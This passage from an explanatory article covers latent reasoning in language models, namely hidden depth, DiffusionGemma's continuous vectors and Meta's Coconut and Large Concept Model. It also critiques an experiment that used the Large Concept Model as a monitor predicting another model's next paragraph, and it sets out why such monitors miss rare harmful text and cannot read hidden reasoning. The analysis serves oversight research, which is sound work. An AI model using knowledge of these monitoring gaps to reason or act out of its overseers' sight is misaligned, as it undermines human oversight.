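Pachocki's figure also leaves open whether hidden depth adds up from one token to the next. In every transformer, the computation at later tokens can use vectors stored at earlier positions. If the first loop at one token could use the output of the last loop at the previous token, hidden depth would add up along the text. OpenAI has not published enough of the architecture to settle this.

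DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, is closer to latent reasoning in the strict sense. It refines its text over several steps and passes continuous vectors as well as words from one step to the next, so Redwood Research counts it as having high hidden depth. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what those vectors encode, but Redwood Research expects such methods to become less effective as models grow.

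Meta does not appear to have put any of its three designs into a product. It released training code for the Large Concept Model but no trained model, and published code for Coconut. Its work on sentence vectors has advanced the most since 2025, with Omnilingual SONAR in June 2026. Hao and colleagues revised the Coconut paper in August 2026 and kept the paper's claim about search. CoCoMix seems to have had no comparable follow-up from Meta. One Meta researcher, Joshua Saxe, signed the 2025 paper on monitoring, but its authors wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit Meta.

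### A Large Concept Model as a monitor

In an informal experiment, the Large Concept Model was instead proposed as a tool for overseeing ordinary language models. It would predict another model's next paragraph as a single vector, and if that paragraph looked harmful, the other model could be stopped before writing it. A paragraph has a more stable meaning than a token, and predicting one vector is faster than generating a paragraph word by word.

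The experimenters collected a million samples, each with a prompt and up to 19 paragraphs written by Llama 3.2 3B. They encoded every paragraph with SONAR and trained small versions of the regression model to predict the next paragraph's vector. They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity to the actual vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

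| Predictor | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Large Concept Model, 24 layers | 0.54 |
| Large Concept Model, 2 layers, 48 times smaller | 0.53 |
| Their own version of the same design, 5 layers | 0.525 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, further trained for the task | 0.51 |

A similarity of 0.53 leaves about 72% of the true vector's squared length unexplained. A monitor might score about as well without reading anything, by always guessing the average vector. Qiu and colleagues' figures for SONAR vectors of video captions imply that this guess would score about 0.54, and that two unrelated captions have a similarity of about 0.30. Paragraphs on many subjects probably vary more than captions, which would lower that score, but the experimenters did not report a constant guess as a control.

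The Large Concept Model's predictions generally scored higher than text that Llama 3.2 3B wrote with some randomness from the same prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because regression predicts an average of the likely continuations, and an average tends to be closer to the real paragraph than any single plausible continuation. Averaging could also explain why a model 48 times smaller did almost as well.

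The exception was the first paragraph after the prompt, where the Large Concept Model scored 0.78 and Llama 0.91. That paragraph is often a title that the prompt specifies. A score of 0.78 shows that the model picks up the subject, and the printed examples agree. Asked for an overview of a book on mapping species, it predicted a passage about species mapping. For a later paragraph of a climate article, it predicted the same sentence about climate change three times. (The real paragraph printed beside it is about a church schism, so the other model had wandered off or the example is mixed up.)

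These scores might be enough to guess a paragraph's topic, but a monitor has to detect unusual paragraphs. Harmful paragraphs are rare, so an average of likely continuations will barely reflect them. The monitor could instead raise an alarm when the real paragraph is far from the prediction, but at an average similarity of 0.53, many harmless paragraphs would also trigger it. The experimenters did not test whether the monitor catches harmful text. It also would not have access to the other model's reasoning, since it receives only the text and predicts what usually comes next.
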